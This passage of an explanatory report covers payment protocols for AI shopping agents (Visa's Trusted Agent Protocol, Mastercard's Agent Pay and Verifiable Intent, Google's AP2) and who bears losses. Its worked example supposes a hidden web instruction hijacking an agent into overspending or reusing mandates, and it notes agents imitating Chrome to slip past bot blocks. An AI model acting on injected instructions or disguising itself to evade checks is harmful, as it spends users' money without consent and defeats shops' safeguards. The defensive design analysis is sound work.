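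They also concede that their system may not work for people who cannot "afford to be identifiable", and that small sources of traffic need privacy. They mention private rate limiting as something to explore, but the current draft has no way to authenticate anonymously. For now, signing honestly makes an agent easier to block, and agents that imitate Chrome may still get through.

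## Agent payments at Visa, Mastercard and Google

A signed request shows a shop which company sent an agent, but before taking payment the shop also needs to know whether a customer agreed to the purchase. Online card payment relies on a person looking at a checkout page and clicking "buy". Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, points out that an agent may make a purchase some time after its user consents, without anyone seeing a checkout page. If something goes wrong, the bank still has to find out what the user authorised and whether the agent kept to it.

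Payment companies have treated agent identity and user authorisation as separate problems. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay help shops recognise agents that a card network has approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent record what the user authorised. Shops may need both, because an approved agent can still buy something its user never asked for.

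### Recognising an approved agent

Visa launched the Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with Cloudflare, on October 14, 2025 (Visa, 2025). Shops had reason to want it because filters that block bots could also block a paying customer's agent, and visits from AI services to US retail sites had risen by more than 4,700% in a year, according to Adobe data that Visa cited.

An agent's developer first applies to a Visa program called Intelligent Commerce. If Visa approves the agent, the agent receives its own signing key and Visa adds it to a registry. On a shop's site, the agent then signs its requests and can include three kinds of information:

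- Agent intent, which shows whether the agent wants details of a product or wants to buy it.
- Consumer recognition, which shows whether the user already has an account or has visited the shop before.
- Payment information, which is optional and supports the shop's preferred way of taking payment.

The shop, or a delivery network such as Cloudflare, checks the signature against Visa's registry.

Mastercard's Agent Pay does this much the same way. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, explain that both schemes use Web Bot Auth and add a label that separates browsing from paying. Both also require the single-use number that is optional in ordinary Web Bot Auth. Visa and Mastercard host the key directories themselves, at least at first, rather than leaving this to deployers, so a valid signature also shows that a card network has admitted the agent. Cloudflare planned a setting that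 would let all these agents past a shop's other bot defences.

Mastercard's Agent Pay also ties an agent's admission to its payment credentials. Legal Context Protocol describes a "know your agent" registration followed by agentic tokens, which are payment credentials that stand in for the card number. Shops can accept these tokens through their usual card payment fields. According to *Trust Me, I’m an Agent* (Birch, 2026), Mastercard's position is that only registered agents can transact.

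This approval process gives the networks even more power over agents than Cloudflare has. In an interview with VentureBeat at the launch, Visa's Rubail Birwadker did not detail the approval criteria or say whether Visa charges a fee, and Visa declined to say how many agents it had approved. VentureBeat warned that the process could favour large technology companies over startups. Someone who runs an agent at home would also have to register it, and an agent that Mastercard turned down could not pay through Agent Pay.

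### AP2 and its mandates

Google announced AP2 on September 16, 2025, a month before Visa's launch. AP2 limits what an agent can do, whether or not anyone has approved the agent. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Users state their limits in signed records called mandates, and ordinary software, not a language model, checks each purchase against them.

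The first version of AP2 had three mandates. An intent mandate set the conditions for buying something in the user's absence, a cart mandate recorded the user's approval of exact items and a price, and a payment mandate showed the card network and the user's bank that an agent was involved.

The current version, 0.2, has two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the user's wallet and the payment companies. Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet, while a closed one specifies an exact purchase. A user who is present approves the closed mandates directly. A user who will be away approves open mandates, and the agent later signs closed ones that must meet the open ones' conditions.

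Users approve mandates on a "trusted surface", such as a wallet app or a separate part of the agent's own app, which must not rely on a language model. AP2 lets users sign with their own credential, so they can authorise many different agents without shops needing a relationship with any of them. Alternatively, the company that provides the agent can sign after asking the user. This is simpler to set up, but the shop and the bank then have only the company's assurance that the user agreed. Delegation tokens issued by an OpenID Provider have the same weakness.

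### Verifiable Intent and the FIDO Alliance

Mastercard released Verifiable Intent in March 2026. It developed the system with Google and planned to build it into Agent Pay, as Fintech News Singapore reported. AP2 sets out how the parties agree on a user's permission, and Verifiable Intent is a way to prove that permission later to a bank, network or shop. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) describes a chain of three signed layers:

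1. A credential provider, such as the user's bank, links the user and their card to a key on the user's device. This lasts about a year.
2. The user signs the limits with that key and names the agent's key. This lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
3. The agent signs the details of one purchase, with one part for the card network and another for the shop. This lasts about five minutes.

If the user approves the exact purchase, the chain needs only the first two layers, and the user's approval lasts about 15 minutes.

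The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced on April 28 that it would develop standards for agent payments, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. The alliance says members from Visa and Mastercard chair its payments group, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a new group on agent authentication. AP2's documentation leaves further standardisation to these two groups. McConvey (2026) reported in September that Visa and Mastercard were also working with the payments company Ant International to make their protocols compatible.

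### A pair of shoes for under $120

In this invented purchase, Ana asks her agent to buy running shoes from a shop called Northside if the price falls below $120. The agent drafts the conditions, the trusted surface displays them, and Ana approves with her fingerprint. Her approval creates two open mandates. The checkout mandate allows a purchase from Northside, and the payment mandate allows a single payment to Northside of up to $119.99. Both include the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them would also need the matching secret key to use them.

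Two days later, while Ana is at work, the agent finds a pair for $110. Northside signs a statement of the order, and the agent signs closed mandates for it. Each party then sees a different set of records:

| Party | Mandates it sees | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's wallet | Open and closed payment mandates | The $110 is within the limit and goes to Northside |
| Card network | The payment mandates, if the wallet forwards them | The same |
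| Northside | Open and closed checkout mandates | The order is the one it signed and meets Ana's conditions |
| Northside's payment processor | Payment mandates, together with a payment token from the wallet | The payment belongs to this order |
| Ana's agent | All four | Signed receipts from Northside and the processor, which confirm the result |

The wallet can approve the payment without learning which shoes Ana is buying, because the payment mandate contains only a hash of the order. In a dispute, the same hash shows which checkout and payment records belong together.

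Suppose the shoes cost $135 and a hidden instruction on a web page hijacks the agent, which tries to buy them anyway. The agent can sign a closed payment mandate for $135, but the wallet compares 13,500 cents with the limit of 11,999, returns an error and releases no payment token. The agent cannot raise the limit, because any change would invalidate the signature on the open mandate.

Now suppose the agent buys a $110 pair in size 9, but Ana wears size 7. The shop and the price are right, so the purchase passes every check. Ana could have prevented this by approving a list of acceptable products. AP2 compares product IDs, so Northside would then have rejected any pair whose ID was not on the list.

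But the agent drafts that list too, and Ana might not notice a mistake in it. In a sample mandate in AP2's documentation, the shoe size appears only in the product's ID, not in its title. Verifiable Intent has a similar gap, since software enforces the amount and the payee but brand, colour and size are only informational. If a request doesn't name a specific product, a shop can ask the user to come back and confirm, but this makes using an agent less convenient.

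### Reused mandates and other weaknesses

A hijacked agent could also try to use Ana's mandates twice. Two pairs at $110 each would cost her $220, even though each purchase is within the limit. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* therefore forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the shop or payment company has rejected the previous attempt. The documentation recommends that ordinary software guard the agent's key, so that a hijacked language model cannot sign a second purchase.

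Wallets, networks and processors may also reject the second purchase, but AP2 does not require them to. The mandatory protection therefore depends on the company that built the agent, even though AP2 is supposed to work with untrusted agents.

For repeat purchases, users can set a total budget, which South and colleagues' delegation tokens lacked, but someone has to keep a running total to enforce it. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) point out that two simultaneous requests can together exceed a spending limit if both are checked against the same balance. They propose reserving the money first, then issuing a credential that works once, for one exact transaction. They work for ChainIT, which sells such a system, and their paper describes a design but does not test AP2.

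According to *AP2 Human-Present*, an issue filed on the project's GitHub page, the earlier version could also let a payment go through for an amount that didn't match the cart. Version 0.2 requires the payment mandate to contain the hash of the order, and the processor must check that the payment belongs to that order.

According to an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, Verifiable Intent's limits cover what an agent may buy and how it may pay, but not the circumstances when it acts. If Ana had bought shoes herself that morning and forgotten to tell the agent, the mandate would still allow it to buy another pair.

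### Who bears the loss

Ana may be able to return the wrong shoes. If Northside refuses, she can dispute the charge with her bank, which may take the money back from the shop (a chargeback). It is less clear who should lose the money when the agent made the mistake. In October 2025, Visa had not yet published detailed guidance on disputes over agent purchases, and Birwadker gave VentureBeat no specifics. VentureBeat presumed that the existing chargeback system would apply.

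AP2 supplies evidence to help the card networks assign liability, but it leaves dispute handling to others. Verifiable Intent also excludes dispute handling.

The mandates would protect Ana if Northside had charged her $135, because they would show that she never agreed to that price. But they could count against her in a dispute over the wrong size. She allowed any pair from Northside below $120, and the shop could use the mandates to prove that it kept to her conditions. Mastercard lists chargebacks against shops and liability for agent companies among the risks that Verifiable Intent addresses. Good proof of consent protects users from overcharging, but it may leave them to pay for an agent's bad choice unless the agent's provider or the network offers a refund.

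Someone also has to collect the evidence. The wallet and payment companies can provide the payment mandate, but only the shop or the agent can provide the checkout mandate, and AP2 has no automatic way to request it. EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip card specifications, has drafted a framework that could help. It includes services that would let companies involved in a payment look up what the consumer authorised, even after the transaction, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

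### Live use

In July 2026, Visa announced live agent transactions in Europe with more than 30 banks and merchants, including lastminute.com and Frasers. Mastercard says all its European card issuers can now use Agent Pay, and it has worked with Danske Bank to complete Denmark's first payment made entirely by an AI agent. Birch, who collected these announcements in October, does not say how many purchases agents have made on either network.

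There are better signs of demand from Meta's agent, Muse. Meta said in October that shopping was Muse's most common use so far, with an average purchase of more than $200. Birch does not say whether those purchases used any of the protocols described here. However, PYMNTS found that while 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

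### The five questions

The payment schemes cover one of the areas where Chan and colleagues suggested trying IDs first, and they give the strongest evidence of consent among the three cases.

1. Does it identify the instance? Not reliably. Visa issues a key to each approved agent, which may have many users. A deployer could create a new key for every session and put it in the AP2 mandates, but AP2 does not require this. A mandate does at least lead to one user's task.
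2. Does it lead to someone answerable? Yes, usually to several parties. The bank knows the cardholder, and the network knows who registered the agent. The bank can keep the cardholder's name confidential until there is a reason to release it, much as Chan and colleagues proposed for identity binding. Birch cautions that registration with a network is not legally recognised proof of whom an agent acts for. If a shell company is behind the agent, its credential is "a well-signed statement about nobody".
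3. Does it carry safety information? Hardly any. Visa's approval may reflect some testing, but shops cannot tell how much without knowing the criteria. A payment mandate can include fraud signals, but neither kind of mandate has a dedicated field for a system card, a certificate or past incidents. AP2's designers intended the limits to work even if the agent is unsafe, which is reasonable for a $120 purchase, but those limits cover only purchases and payments.
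4. Does it link sub-agents to their origin? Not yet. One agent could in principle pass a mandate to another, but AP2 leaves this out of the current version.
5. Does it help others stop or repair harm? Yes, where the harm is a bad payment. The wallet can refuse the payment beforehand, and a refund or chargeback can reverse it afterwards. This is the only one of the three cases with an established way to undo what an agent did.

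The card networks could also do part of what Chan and colleagues wanted in the faulty agent scenario. If an agent bought unwanted goods from several unrelated shops, the network that handled all the payments could connect the complaints, provided each payment identified the agent. PYMNTS reports that EMVCo may develop ways to identify agents and mark their payments.

But the spam and malformed requests in that scenario involve no payment, so the forum's owner has no mandate to inspect and no charge to dispute. The Philadelphia police would also have had neither for the false tip.
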